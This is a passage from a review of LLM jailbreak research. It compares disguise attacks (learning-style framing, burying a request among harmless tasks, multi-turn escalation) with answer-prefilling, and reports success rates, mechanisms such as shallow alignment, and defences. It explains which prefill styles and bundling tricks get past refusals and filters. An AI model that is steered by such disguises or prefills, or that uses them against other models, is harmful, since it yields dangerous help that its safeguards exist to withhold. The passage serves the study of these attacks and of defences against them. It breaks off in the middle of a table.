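| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 74% | 32% | 14% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 50% | 8% | 34% | 0% |

The newer reasoning models from OpenAI, along with Claude 4, mostly resisted role-play commands, DrAttack and PAIR. But Claude 4 answered nearly every learning-style question and o1 answered more than half, so resisting those three attacks doesn't imply resisting disguise in general. Only o3 resisted all the attacks reasonably well. Gemini 2.5 Pro was still vulnerable to role-play commands. The comparison puts PAIR at a disadvantage, because PAIR normally adapts to the target's replies and Luo and colleagues sent only its final prompt, once. All of these models date from 2025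 or earlier, so the table doesn't show how the leading models of late 2026 would respond.

The success rates come from string matching, which tends to overstate success. The researchers searched the first 150 characters of each reply for 37 phrases, most of them typical of refusals. They also had GPT-5 judge the replies of five models and got similar rates, including 96% for both Claude 4 and GPT-4o. But GPT-5's instructions were broad. A reply counted as a success if it contained restricted, harmful or "target-aligned" content, whether or not anyone could use it.

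Perhaps the best evidence that models react to wording more than purpose comes from a control experiment. Luo and colleagues made harmless versions of harmful requests by adding a negation or changing a noun, so that a request about a bomb became one about a bomb-shaped cake. All nine models tested answered the disguised harmful questions more often than these harmless ones. GPT-4o answered 92% of the disguised questions and 64% of the harmless ones, and Claude 4 answered 98% and 74%. Alarming words in a harmless request seem to have caused more refusals than a harmful purpose in calm language. The gap may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because the list of phrases used to detect refusals included words such as "illegal", so a helpful reply that opened by mentioning the law would have counted as a refusal.

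Changing the pretext from academic curiosity to a film or a historical setting, or removing it, made only a modest difference to the success rate. The attack seems to work because the request no longer reads as an order to produce something harmful. A critic could say that this makes it a different request, since encyclopedias cover how many dangerous things work. *ClearHarm* was designed to avoid this dual-use problem, but no one has published a test of the learning-style questions on that set.

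If models fail because they don't recognise a harmful purpose, stating it for them should help. Luo and colleagues had a language model spell out the intention behind each question before the target model answered. The attack's success rate fell from 92% to 38% on GPT-4o and from 98% to 56% on Claude 4, but it didn't change on ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 and rose from 92% to 98% on Google's open-weight Gemma 3. The results support the view that disguise hides the purpose from some models, though part of the drop is extra caution. The share of harmless requests that GPT-4o answered also fell, from 64% to 42%. Where the success rate stayed high, the model may have been told the question's purpose and answered anyway.

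### Burying a request among harmless tasks

An attacker can also hide a harmful request among several ordinary ones. The attacker relies on the model, or a filter in front of it, assessing the message as a whole without examining each part.

Shang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Deeply Detect Complex Malicious Queries?*, proposed an early version of this idea. They supposed that a model first tries to check a whole message for harm but, if the message is too confusing, breaks it into smaller parts and answers those without checking them again. They based an attack called IntentObfuscator on this hypothesis. One version leaves the harmful sentence unchanged and surrounds it with harmless text whose grammar has been scrambled. The other rewrites the harmful sentence so that it has more than one meaning.

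On AdvBench's 520 requests, the scrambled-text version had an average success rate of 72.0% across GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Alibaba's Qwen-max and a model from the Chinese company Baichuan, and the ambiguous version averaged 66.4%. A popular handwritten jailbreak averaged 59.7% on the same models, so the gains look modest. They were largest on Qwen-max, where scrambled text raised the rate from 25.8% to 55.2%. On Baichuan's model, both versions did slightly worse than the handwritten prompt. Shang and colleagues also generated 312,000 candidate prompts for the scrambled-text version and kept 520 after filtering, so the rates describe selected prompts rather than typical ones. High success rates alone don't confirm the hypothesis about how the model processes a confusing message.

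Tian and Tandon (2026), in *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks*, gave the idea a precise form. They call a harmful request and the harmless tasks around it a bundle. Every task has an estimated probability of being harmful, which might come from a safety classifier. Someone who sees the bundle doesn't know which task the sender really cares about, and Tian and Tandon assume that each is equally likely. The bundle's apparent harmfulness is then the average over its *k* tasks:

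$$r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i$$

Suppose the harmful request has a probability of 0.9 and each harmless task has a probability of 0.02. With four harmless tasks the average is

$$\frac{0.9 + 4 \times 0.02}{5} = 0.196$$

A filter that rejects anything above 0.2 would accept this bundle. It would reject the same harmful request bundled with only three harmless tasks, because the average would then be 0.24.

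Tian and Tandon define perfect concealment as a bundle of tasks whose average suspiciousness equals that of the whole collection, since seeing such a bundle wouldn't change anyone's estimate of harmful intent. They prove that finding a small bundle with exactly this average is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. But a filter that only checked whether the average was below a threshold would be easy to defeat. The attacker could add the least suspicious tasks one at a time until the average was low enough, which always gives the smallest bundle that passes.

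But real filters need not average. One that scored each task separately and used the highest score would give the invented bundle 0.9, regardless of how many harmless tasks it contained. Another could estimate the chance that at least one task is harmful. If the tasks are independent, that chance is

$$1 - (0.1 \times 0.98^4) \approx 0.908$$

By this measure, extra tasks make the bundle look very slightly worse. Averaging shows which task the sender probably wants, but for a safety filter it matters more whether the message contains anything harmful.

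Tian and Tandon sent every query to the target models without filtering, so their experiments don't settle how real filters behave. They combined 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench with 50 harmless language tasks, such as translation and labelling sentences, and used Llama Guard to estimate the probabilities. For each harmful request, they drew 20 bundles of each size from two to six tasks, and Qwen3-32B turned each bundle into a single natural-sounding query. Together with the plain request, this gave up to 101 tries per harmful request.

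Qwen3-4B answered 3% of the plain requests. At least one query succeeded on 86% of targets once the search included bundles of two tasks, and on 96% once it included bundles of six. For a later version, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the success rate rose from 35% to 73%. The two versions have the same number of parameters but were trained differently, while Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters all ended between 96% and 99%. Within this range, training made more difference than size.

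Most of the gain came with much smaller bundles than the averaging model predicts. The harmful requests had an average estimated probability of 0.974 and the harmless tasks 0.006, so a bundle of two still scored about 0.49. Tian and Tandon set their standard for full concealment at about 0.10, roughly the average in a mix of 10% harmful and 90% harmless tasks. Reaching it would typically have taken almost ten tasks, but the largest bundle they tested had six. Qwen3-4B complied with bundles that are obviously suspicious under the theory, which suggests that something other than a low average was responsible.

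The rewriting may have been responsible. The composed queries printed in the study often framed the harmful request as educational, in addition to combining it with other tasks. When a smaller model wrote the queries from the same bundles, the rate on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 dropped from 73% to 57%. The study also compared a single try of the plain request with 20 bundles of each size. Repeating the plain request would have added little, because the target models ran at temperature zero, which makes their answers nearly deterministic. A fairer control would have been 20 rewrites of the harmful request with no extra tasks, which the study did not include.

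### Spreading a request over several turns

An attacker can begin a conversation with something acceptable and move towards the harmful request, asking each time for only a little more than the model has already provided. The model reads its own earlier answers as context, which can make the next request look like an ordinary follow-up. Crescendo attacks work this way, starting with a harmless question about the subject. In a different method, Jigsaw Puzzles, the attacker sends fragments of a request over several messages and has the model put them together.

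Li and colleagues measured the effect by asking follow-up questions after the nested story. With a separate set of requests, GPT-4's harm score rose from 24%, just above the minimum, to 40.0% with one related follow-up, 49.3% with two and 53.0% with three. GPT-3.5's score rose from 40% to 52%. In an automated version, a second model used the story to generate requests for more specific detail over three rounds. On JailbreakBench, this raised GPT-4o's score from 22.8% to 57.4%, but Llama-3-70B's only from 22.8% to 34.6%.

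On most of the models tested, follow-ups worked better when they stayed close to the story. When the researchers sent new harmful requests in plain words after the initial attack, GPT-4's score fell from 41.6% to about 28%. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 also scored lower, although Falcon, another small open-weight model, scored slightly higher. In most cases, then, the story made one line of questioning seem acceptable without stopping the models from refusing other requests later in the conversation. This fits the idea that the disguise works by obscuring what the user wants.

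### When the disguise changes the answer

All of these methods alter the request or its surroundings, which can make the answer worse, as *The Jailbreak Tax* found for PAIR and other rewriting attacks. A disguise that works by making the request unclear may also make it harder for the model to identify what to answer.

IntentObfuscator's scrambled-text version produced irrelevant or invented replies on 17% of requests across the four models, and the figure reached 30% on the GPT models. The ambiguous version averaged 8%. Li and colleagues likewise found that adding layers of fiction helped up to a point, but with too many layers the model's replies could stray from the original aim.

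Tian and Tandon measured the loss more systematically. A small judge model rated from 0 to 1 how fully each reply carried out the harmful request. The average fell from 0.233 for plain requests to 0.061 for bundles of six on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, and from 0.128 to 0.068 on Qwen3-8B. Scores generally declined as bundles grew on four of the six models, and showed no consistent trend on the other two. The model that writes the query can also lose the request before the target model sees it, for instance by turning a demand for instructions into a request for a general discussion.

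These averages include every refusal and failed attempt, and Tian and Tandon warn that they don't show successful answers losing track of the target. A larger bundle could reduce the number of successes without making each one worse. Still, Qwen3-4B averaged only 0.076 on bundles of six, even though at least one try had succeeded on 96% of the targets. An attacker using this method should expect to discard most of the replies.

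The learning-style questions seem to reduce answer quality less. GPT-4 rated the successful answers from 0 to 2 on whether someone could act on them and, separately, on whether they would apply to similar cases. The averages were 1.38 and 1.36, compared with 1.20 and 1.21 for PAP. Human raters gave somewhat higher scores to answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. None of the raters checked the answers against known facts, as *The Jailbreak Tax* did, so a detailed, confident but wrong answer could still have scored well.

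Defenders of the disguise view can also cite attacks in which people follow up on a poor first answer. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Nathaniel Li, Ziwen Han and colleagues (2024) had human testers attack defended models through conversation. The testers succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests, while automated single-message attacks had reported success rates below 10% against the same defences. The testers also recovered hazardous biology knowledge from models trained to remove it, which suggests that the answers weren't merely vague.

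A human attacker can notice that a reply has strayed from the request, ask for the missing part and drop a disguise that is making the answers less useful. Tests that send one fixed prompt leave out these corrections, so they may understate what a patient attacker can get. To make them, though, the attacker must be able to recognise a bad answer.

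## The case that refusal depends on the first words of the answer

People who consider prefilling the more serious weakness argue that training models to recognize harmful requests hidden in puzzles and stories would not help against an attacker who states the request plainly and prefills the answer. One sentence at the start of the answer can be enough to make the model comply.

The argument depends on alignment being shallow, meaning that developers have mostly taught models to begin with a refusal and have done much less to stop them from continuing a harmful answer once it has begun.

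### What a forced opening changes

To simplify, suppose every answer opens either with an agreement, *A*, or with a refusal, *R*. The probability that request *x* leads to harmful help, *H*, is then

$$P(H \mid x) = P(A \mid x)\,P(H \mid x, A) + P(R \mid x)\,P(H \mid x, R)$$

If a model agrees to a harmful request 1% of the time, gives harmful help in 80% of the answers that open with an agreement, and never gives it after a refusal, then a plain request succeeds 0.8% of the time. If an attacker supplies the agreement, the 1% no longer applies and the success rate is *P(H | x, A)*, or 80%.

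Safety training could lower the chance that the model starts by agreeing to a harmful request, or the chance that it gives harmful help after agreeing. The first change is enough to make the model look safe in ordinary use, but only the second protects against prefilling.

A forced agreement may work less often than a spontaneous one, because a model probably agrees on its own mostly to milder requests and may be more likely to back out of an agreement to a severe one. But an attacker can write a more specific opening than the model would have chosen.

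Models rarely detect that prefilled text isn't theirs. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could detect when someone had inserted text earlier in their side of a conversation. Almost every model did little better than chance unless the question mentioned that possibility.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) measures the effect of a prefill as the compliance rate with it minus the rate without it. The difference is large even for small models released in 2026. In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) sent the 313 StrongREJECT requests to several models, once with no prefill, once with a short fixed prefill and once with a 500-token prefill. A trained classifier judged only the text the model added.

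| Model | No prefill | Short fixed prefill | 500-token prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9% | 65.2% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.0% | 82.7% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 77.3% | 91.7% |

Each figure comes from one try per request, so repeated attempts can't explain the increase. The 500-token prefill is a less realistic threat because an attacker would first need several paragraphs of suitable text. The researchers turned off Qwen3.5's reasoning.

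Yang and colleagues then looked in the models' internal activity for signs that they had detected the harm. They used a method that translates this activity into words from the model's vocabulary, and tracked a refusal signal, based on words about refusing, and a harm signal, based on words about danger or illegality. Both signals weakened as the model processed the prefill. By the end of the prefill, the refusal signal had dropped to about the level seen with harmless requests, while the harm signal remained above that level and was still detectable as the model generated its answer.

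This is some of the most direct evidence for the view because it suggests that a model can lose its tendency to refuse while still recognizing what the request is for. Artificially strengthening the refusal signal cut the short prefill's success rate to between 0% and 1% on Gemma 4, Llama and Qwen3.5. On Gemma 4, however, applying the same correction in random directions cut the rate to 0.3%, so the drop on that model doesn't show that the refusal signal in particular mattered. Random corrections left the rate at 49.5% on Llama and 45.4% on Qwen3.5, which makes the explanation more convincing for those two models.

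### How far into an answer safety training reaches

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of shallow alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared the chat versions of two small open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with the base versions, which were trained to predict text but had no safety training. They took harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark and used GPT-4 to judge the answers.

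The safety-trained Llama model opened with one of two stock refusal phrases on 96.1% of the requests, and the safety-trained Gemma model used a single phrase on 96.7%. The researchers then forced the base models to open with phrases like these. This cut the Llama base model's rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The Gemma base model's rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%.

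Beginning the answer with a few words of apology made a pretrained model with no safety training almost as safe as a safety-trained one. The model had already learned in pretraining that answers that begin as refusals tend to continue as refusals. Safety training could therefore achieve most of the same safety by making those opening words likely and changing little else.

To see whether the trained models had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues obtained a harmful answer to each HEx-PHI request from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safeguards they had removed. They gave the trained and base models the same harmful answer up to each token, and compared the probabilities that the two assigned to the next one. The measure was

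$$D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, h_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, h_{<k})\right)$$

where $h_{<k}$ is the harmful answer before token *k*. The value is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as they diverge. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model's predictions were close to those of a model with no safety training.

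The researchers trace this to how developers train models. People who write example answers don't naturally write ones that start giving dangerous instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores answers that the model produces. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, harmful openings almost never come up, so the developer rarely has a chance to penalise what would follow them. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) develops a formal version of this account, in which training moves only the first few tokens towards refusal and the rest depends on the model's existing tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written.

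If refusal depends on the first words of the answer, a harmful opening should be enough to restore harmful answers. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of harmful answers, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases. Ten tokens raised the figure to 51.5%, twenty to 56.1% and forty to 57.0%. These prefills were the beginnings of real harmful answers, so the results don't show how well a prefill that only agreed to the request would have worked.

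Those figures also limit the claim, because even after forty tokens the model avoided a harmful continuation in 43% of cases. Its safety training therefore had some effect beyond the opening. The model also seems to refuse less often as the harmful text grows longer. The jump that Yang and colleagues found between a short prefill and one of 500 tokens is consistent with this, although a long prefill also gives the model more material to work from.

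Qi and colleagues tested the explanation by further training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then breaks off into a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's usefulness. The success rate of attacks that prefilled forty tokens fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The drop is unsurprising, since the training examples closely resembled the attack.

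The effect on other attacks is stronger evidence. The success rate of an optimised suffix, which the training examples did not contain, fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench. The rate for an attack that only varies how the software samples tokens fell from 84.3% to 1.0% on MaliciousInstruct. Both attacks get past the refusal in the opening words and rely on the model to continue from there, so a model that can recover from a bad start should resist them better. The researchers don't claim that shallow alignment explains every jailbreak. Prateek Mittal, one of the study's senior authors, said in Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper alignment is necessary but not sufficient for more robust defences.

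Llama-2 dates from 2023, but a later measurement suggests that standard training can still leave the middle of an answer weakly protected. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed unsafe text at each position, averaged over three models. Between tokens 20 and 100, a standard method had some effect, scoring 3.3, but a staged version of the training scored 9.0. The staged version also resisted prefilling better.

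### The attack before 2026

People were using prefilling before anyone called alignment shallow. According to Struppek and colleagues, Vega and three colleagues first demonstrated it in 2023, showing that simple prefills worked on early open-weight models. Vega's group called the method a priming attack.

In 2024 Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion used prefilling against hosted models. According to Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, the three combined it with a random search for a suffix and jailbroke every Claude model then available. Anthropic's interface accepted prefills at the time, and the first version of the shallow alignment study warned that attackers could exploit this.

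Later researchers had a second model rewrite each prefill, or began with harmless text and moved towards the harmful request. Most of these studies covered only a few models and a few kinds of prefill, so it remained unclear whether prefilling exploited a general weakness or a fault in particular models.

### Twenty-three kinds of prefill on fifty models

Struppek and colleagues ran the largest test so far, covering 50 open-weight models from six providers. They used ClearHarm and the strict two-judge rule described earlier. They tried the 23 strategies five times each, and gave the plain requests the same total of 115 tries.

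The table gives results for the largest models in the main families. The two columns for five tries compare the best strategy with the best group of five plain requests. The two columns for 115 tries compare the combined results of all the strategies with those of all the plain requests.

| Model | Plain, 5 tries | Best strategy, 5 tries | Plain, 115 tries | Any strategy, 115 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
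| DeepSeek-R1 671B | 53.6% | 96.1% | 83.2% | 99.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 23.5% | 91.1% | 67.0% | 97.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% | 88.3% | 81.0% | 96.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6% | 73.7% | 16.2% | 96.1% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8% | 91.6% | 8.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 87.2% | 7.3% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 32.4% | 0.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning skipped | 14.5% | 90.5% | 29.6% | 100% |
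| GPT-OSS-120B, prefill in reasoning | 0.6% | 17.3% | 0.6% | 25.1% |

Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next Instruct are the clearest cases. Both refused nearly all the plain requests no matter how often the researchers asked, but complied with about nine in ten when the researchers used a single strategy.

Repeated tries without prefilling succeeded on most ClearHarm requests with DeepSeek-R1 and the Llama models, so prefilling had less room to raise the success rate. On StrongREJECT, however, 115 tries without prefilling succeeded on 21.7% of requests with DeepSeek-R1, while the prefills succeeded on 90.1%.

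Thirteen of the 50 models were base models, which had no safety training for a prefill to bypass. With 115 plain tries, they gave harmful help on 70% to 98% of ClearHarm requests. The evidence for prefilling therefore comes from the other 37 models.

#### The kind of prefill matters

An uncensored version of Google's Gemma 3 27B wrote most of the prefills, and simple code scrambled the text of others. The strategies fall into six broad classes: agreeing to help, starting to give the answer, citing an authority or an invented source, imitating an internal message, claiming a good reason, and distorting the text.

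Imitating a system message worked best, with an average success rate of 73.7% across six large models. Invented scholarly citations reached 67.5%, and openings that announced a set of instructions reached 67.3%. Agreeing in general terms, without mentioning the subject, reached only 19.6%, compared with 47.1% when the agreement named the subject. Reversed words and heavy punctuation worked poorly.

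The low success rate for general agreement counts against the simplest version of the theory. If the first few words alone determined whether a model refuses, any opening that agreed to the request should work fairly well. On these models, the opening usually also had to commit the answer to the harmful subject.

One of the three weakest strategies claimed an innocent purpose for the request, much as a framing attack does. It may have failed because the request still made the harm obvious, or because the strategy offered an excuse without beginning an answer. The study didn't separate the two explanations.

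#### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning before the answer can give a model a chance to recover from a prefill. On most reasoning models, Struppek and colleagues placed the prefill at the start of the reasoning, and successful attacks typically produced the harmful material within that reasoning.

GPT-OSS-120B resisted prefilling best. Prefills in its reasoning channel succeeded on 25.1% of requests with all 23 strategies combined. The model usually wrote briefly that the request was not allowed and then refused. When the researchers skipped the reasoning and wrote the start of the final answer instead, the success rate rose to 100%. Skipping the reasoning accounted for some of this increase, since by itself it raised the success rate of 115 plain requests from 0.6% to 29.6%.

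*Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (2026) found a similar difference on three other models. Planted reasoning alone almost never worked, but it succeeded up to 99% of the time when combined with the opening of an answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attacks, so generating text one token at a time doesn't make the weakness unavoidable.

Qwen3-Next Thinking also looks fairly resistant, with the best strategy succeeding 32.4% of the time, but much of that apparent resistance depends on the strict scoring rule. The best strategy would have scored 87.7% under one judge alone and 97.2% under the other, but the two often disagreed about the same answer. In one example from the study, the model worked through harmful advice in its reasoning and then refused. One judge rated the response strongly helpful and the other rated it harmless. Whether this model resists prefilling therefore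 depends partly on whether harmful reasoning counts when a refusal follows it.

Prefills written for a particular model did better. For GPT-OSS-120B, the researchers wrote a prefill that imitated the short safety check the model tends to write first, but approved the request. They based the prefill on borderline requests outside the test set and did little tuning. It succeeded on 92.2% of requests, about as often as the best strategy that skipped the reasoning. Harmful answers averaged 2,912 tokens, compared with 1,754 for the general strategies. A similar prefill succeeded 54.8% of the time on Qwen3-Next Thinking, and 83.8% when it also ended the reasoning early.

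#### Larger models refuse more but resist no better

Struppek and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the same family and found that larger models were not generally more resistant. The success rate with all strategies was close to 100% for many of the models, which could have hidden a difference. A difference would be easier to see in the rates for five tries.

The best group of five plain requests succeeded on 67.0% of ClearHarm with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, 36.3% with the 70-billion version and 23.5% with the 405-billion version. The larger models were much better at refusing these requests. But with the best prefill, the rates were 93.3%, 93.3% and 91.1%. The shallow alignment account predicts this result if the larger models improved mostly in how they begin their answers.

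The pattern is less consistent in other model families. In the Qwen3-2507 Thinking models, the success rate with all strategies rose with size, from 69.8% to 77.7% and then 84.4%. In the original Qwen3 family, the best strategy worked less often as models grew from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, then more often again at 32 billion. Struppek and colleagues suspect that training matters more than size.

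#### What prefilling costs in accuracy

A prefill leaves the request intact, but it can still make the answer worse. In the maths results already described, GPT-OSS-120B's scores fell sharply when the prefill skipped its reasoning. Some of the most successful strategies caused these losses, with a drop of 17.4 percentage points for imitating a system message, 33.9 for announcing a set of instructions and 37.7 for inventing a citation. On difficult science questions, the average loss was smaller, at 14.8 points, and the loss from the prefill written for the model was only 4.1 points.

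Struppek and colleagues argue that the lost reasoning matters less for many harmful requests because they depend on recalling facts. That is plausible for ClearHarm, whose questions are mostly general. The loss would matter more to an attacker who needed help with a difficult technical problem. The researchers did not check whether the harmful answers were correct.

### Three prefills that anyone could write

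Struppek and colleagues gave the attacker 115 tries in their tests. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis tested what an attacker could do with three. Their prefills were short restatements of the request that differed mainly in punctuation and layout, and a program could produce them without another model. They tried each prefill once on each of the first 100 AdvBench requests and counted a request as a success if any of the three worked.

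The combined success rate was 22% on Gemma-7B, 90% on Llama-3.1-8B and 99% on Qwen3-8B. Without an attack, all three models refused more than 93% of the requests. Qwen had the highest refusal rate without an attack, yet prefilling succeeded against it most often, so a high refusal rate was a poor predictor of resistance to prefilling.

A slight change to the standard prefill's punctuation raised its success rate on Qwen from 61% to 98% of requests, but made little difference on the other two models. Combining the three prefills helped most on Llama, where the best single one had reached 77%. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis suggest that a model may reject an opening that is too unlike its usual style. None of the three models naturally began its answers the way the standard prefill does, even when the request was harmless.

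Gemma-7B is the main exception. It often continued from the opening and then broke off to refuse, sometimes before finishing a point. Qi and colleagues later trained this behaviour into Llama-2, but Gemma shows that an ordinary small model can have some of it without that training. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis have no definite explanation for why Gemma does this more than the other models. Their hybrid attack, which optimises a string inside the model's answer, did somewhat better on Gemma, at 31%, but that figure comes from a different set of 100 requests.

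The study also found that prefilling took much less computing time than optimising suffixes. The prefilling experiments on all three models, including the judging, took about 7 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Optimising a separate suffix for each of the 100 requests took about 64 hours and worked far less often, with success rates on Gemma and Llama close to those of plain requests. The researchers warn that their version of the suffix attack did unusually badly. Published success rates for the same method on Llama-2-7B range from 23.7% to 88%, so the gap in effectiveness may be smaller than their results suggest, though the gap in computing time is harder to dismiss.

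### Why prefill a model whose safeguards can be removed?

Someone who can write the first words of an open-weight model's answer usually has the model's parameters too, and could use them to remove the safeguards altogether. Critics can therefore reasonably ask whether prefilling adds any danger.

Qi and colleagues' own results support the objection. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 pairs of harmful requests and answers. After two updates to the model, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4%. After six, it was 87.9%, well above the 57.0% they reached with forty prefilled tokens. The training took little data or computation on a model of that size.

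The same experiment also supports the idea that the first words matter, because the harmful training changed the model's predictions most at the start of the answer. When the researchers limited how much the predictions for the first five tokens could change, a full run of this training left the attack success rate at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the limit. A company that lets customers train its hosted models could impose such a limit, but someone training a downloaded model could leave it out.

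Attackers can also edit a model's weights, using software that identifies a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with refusal and removes it from the parameters. Struppek and colleagues tested edited versions of three models, making five plain attempts at each ClearHarm request. The edited models gave harmful help on 78.2% of requests for Qwen3-Next Thinking, 91.6% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 98.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. These rates are close to those for all 23 prefill strategies combined, but took far fewer attempts to reach.

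The edited Qwen models also gave more detailed answers than prefilling did. GPT-5.2 compared the best answer from each method and chose the edited model's in 85.8% of cases for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. For GPT-OSS-120B, it chose the prefilled answer in 86.9% of cases. The comparison probably favoured prefilling, because its best answer was picked from many more attempts.

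The usual reply is that prefilling takes much less skill and computing than editing a model's weights. *INSEP* (2026), a proposed defence against weight editing, notes that a prefill changes no parameters and doesn't require the attacker to locate the refusal pattern. The attacker only has to add a few words to the model's input. This works as soon as a model is released, even if the model is too large for the attacker to retrain.

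The reply is strongest against attacks that require optimisation or training. It is weaker against edited models, because one skilled person can edit a model and publish it for others to download. Struppek and colleagues got their edited models from a public website and used one to write most of their prefills. If a good edited copy of the same model exists, an attacker with enough hardware to run it gains little from prefilling.

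Prefilling adds more danger when nobody has published an edited copy of the model, or when editing has damaged the model. It also matters on hosted services that accept partly written answers, because users can write the opening without access to the model's parameters.

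## Success rates of both attacks on the same models

Most of the experiments described so far tested either disguises or prefills, and their success rates are hard to compare because they used different models, requests and judges. A few studies avoid much of this problem by running both attacks on the same model.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *Prefill-Based Jailbreak*, sending all 520 AdvBench requests to six hosted models. The figures here come from the paper's first version (April 2025). A later version covers fourteen models.

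### Six hosted models

The researchers chose models that accepted a partly written answer, ranked highly on a public leaderboard and had many users on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. OpenAI's models after GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't qualify because they don't support prefilling. The results therefore show how well prefilling works where the provider allows it.

ReNeLLM, which rewords a request and places it inside another task, and PAIR represented the disguises. The fixed prefill was a general phrase that began to answer the request. For the adaptive prefill, a second model read the request *q*, the last prefill *p* and the target's answer *r*, then wrote a new prefill:

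$$p_{i+1} = A(q, p_i, r_i), \qquad r_{i+1} = M(q, p_{i+1})$$

Here *A* is the attacking model and *M* is the target. A judge model checked each answer, and the search stopped when the judge accepted one or *A* reached a set number of revisions. The instructions given to *A* suggested logical argument, appeals to authority and role-play. An adaptive prefill can therefore use the same kinds of persuasion as a framing attack, but it puts them in the answer and leaves the request in plain words.

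The table shows the success rates according to a model judge. The averages in the last row are calculated from the six results above them.

| Model | PAIR | ReNeLLM | Fixed prefill | Adaptive prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 45.8% | 81.5% | 57.1% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 42.2% | 76.4% | 48.7% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 39.0% | 72.9% | 36.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50.8% | 89.6% | 91.0% | 99.2% |
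| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.9% | 63.7% | 4.0% | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.3% | 37.7% | 12.1% | 22.7% |
| Average | 35.3% | 70.3% | 41.6% | 67.8% |

ReNeLLM succeeded more often than the fixed prefill on every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the fixed prefill succeeded on about seven more of the 520 requests. The adaptive prefill's success rate was 10 to 18 percentage points higher than ReNeLLM's on the four non-Claude models, but 15 points lower on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 51 points lower on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

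ReNeLLM and the adaptive prefill had similar average success rates, 70% and 68%, but their rates differed by at least nine points on every model. The averages are close only because ReNeLLM's large lead on the two Claude models, where it averaged 51% to the adaptive prefill's 17%, offset the adaptive prefill's smaller lead on the other four, where it averaged 93% to ReNeLLM's 80%. The overall averages depend more on which models the researchers included than on which attack is stronger. Without Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the adaptive prefill would have led, 79% to 72%.

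The choice of disguise matters as much. Compared with PAIR alone, the adaptive prefill had a higher success rate on five of the six models and averaged nearly twice PAIR's rate. Even the fixed prefill had a higher average than PAIR, 42% to PAIR's 35%.

Li and colleagues also scored the answers by string matching, but they considered the results for most attacks on Claude too unreliable to report. On the other four models, the four attacks ranked in the same order under string matching as under the model judge. The researchers describe the string-matching rates as consistently higher than the judge's, but for the fixed prefill on Gemini 2.0 Pro, string matching gave a lower rate (28.7%) than the judge (36.5%).

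The first version of the paper doesn't name the judge, the attacking model or the maximum number of revisions. The table also has no row for plain requests, so it doesn't show how much each attack added. Models usually refuse plain AdvBench requests, which suggests that the higher rates mostly come from the attacks. But a weak attack's success rate could include requests the model would have answered anyway.

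### Claude's cut-off answers

When Li and colleagues used adaptive prefills on the Claude models, the answers often stopped after a few words. The researchers suspected that a separate system was detecting harmful text and ending the response. If so, the 12.2% and 22.7% success rates reflect the combined protection of the model and this filter, and the models might continue a prefilled answer more often without it.

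A filter could also help explain why ReNeLLM did better, since its disguise can carry over into the answer and make it harder to detect than a prefilled answer to a plain request. But the study didn't test this explanation, and the models may have ended the answers themselves. Claude was harder to attack with prefills through Anthropic's service, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that resistance came from Claude's training.

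### Using both attacks at once

An attacker who can write the start of the answer can usually reword the request as well, so Li and colleagues also combined ReNeLLM with each kind of prefill. ReNeLLM with adaptive prefills had the highest success rate on all six models, averaging 92%, compared with 86% for ReNeLLM with a fixed prefill.

Some increase would be expected just from giving the attacker two methods. If ReNeLLM succeeds on a share *a* of requests, a prefill succeeds on a share *b*, and success with one says nothing about success with the other, then trying them separately would succeed at least once on

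$$1 - (1-a)(1-b)$$

of the requests. The table compares the measured rates for the combined attacks with this calculation.

| Model | ReNeLLM with fixed prefill | Calculated for separate use | ReNeLLM with adaptive prefill | Calculated for separate use |
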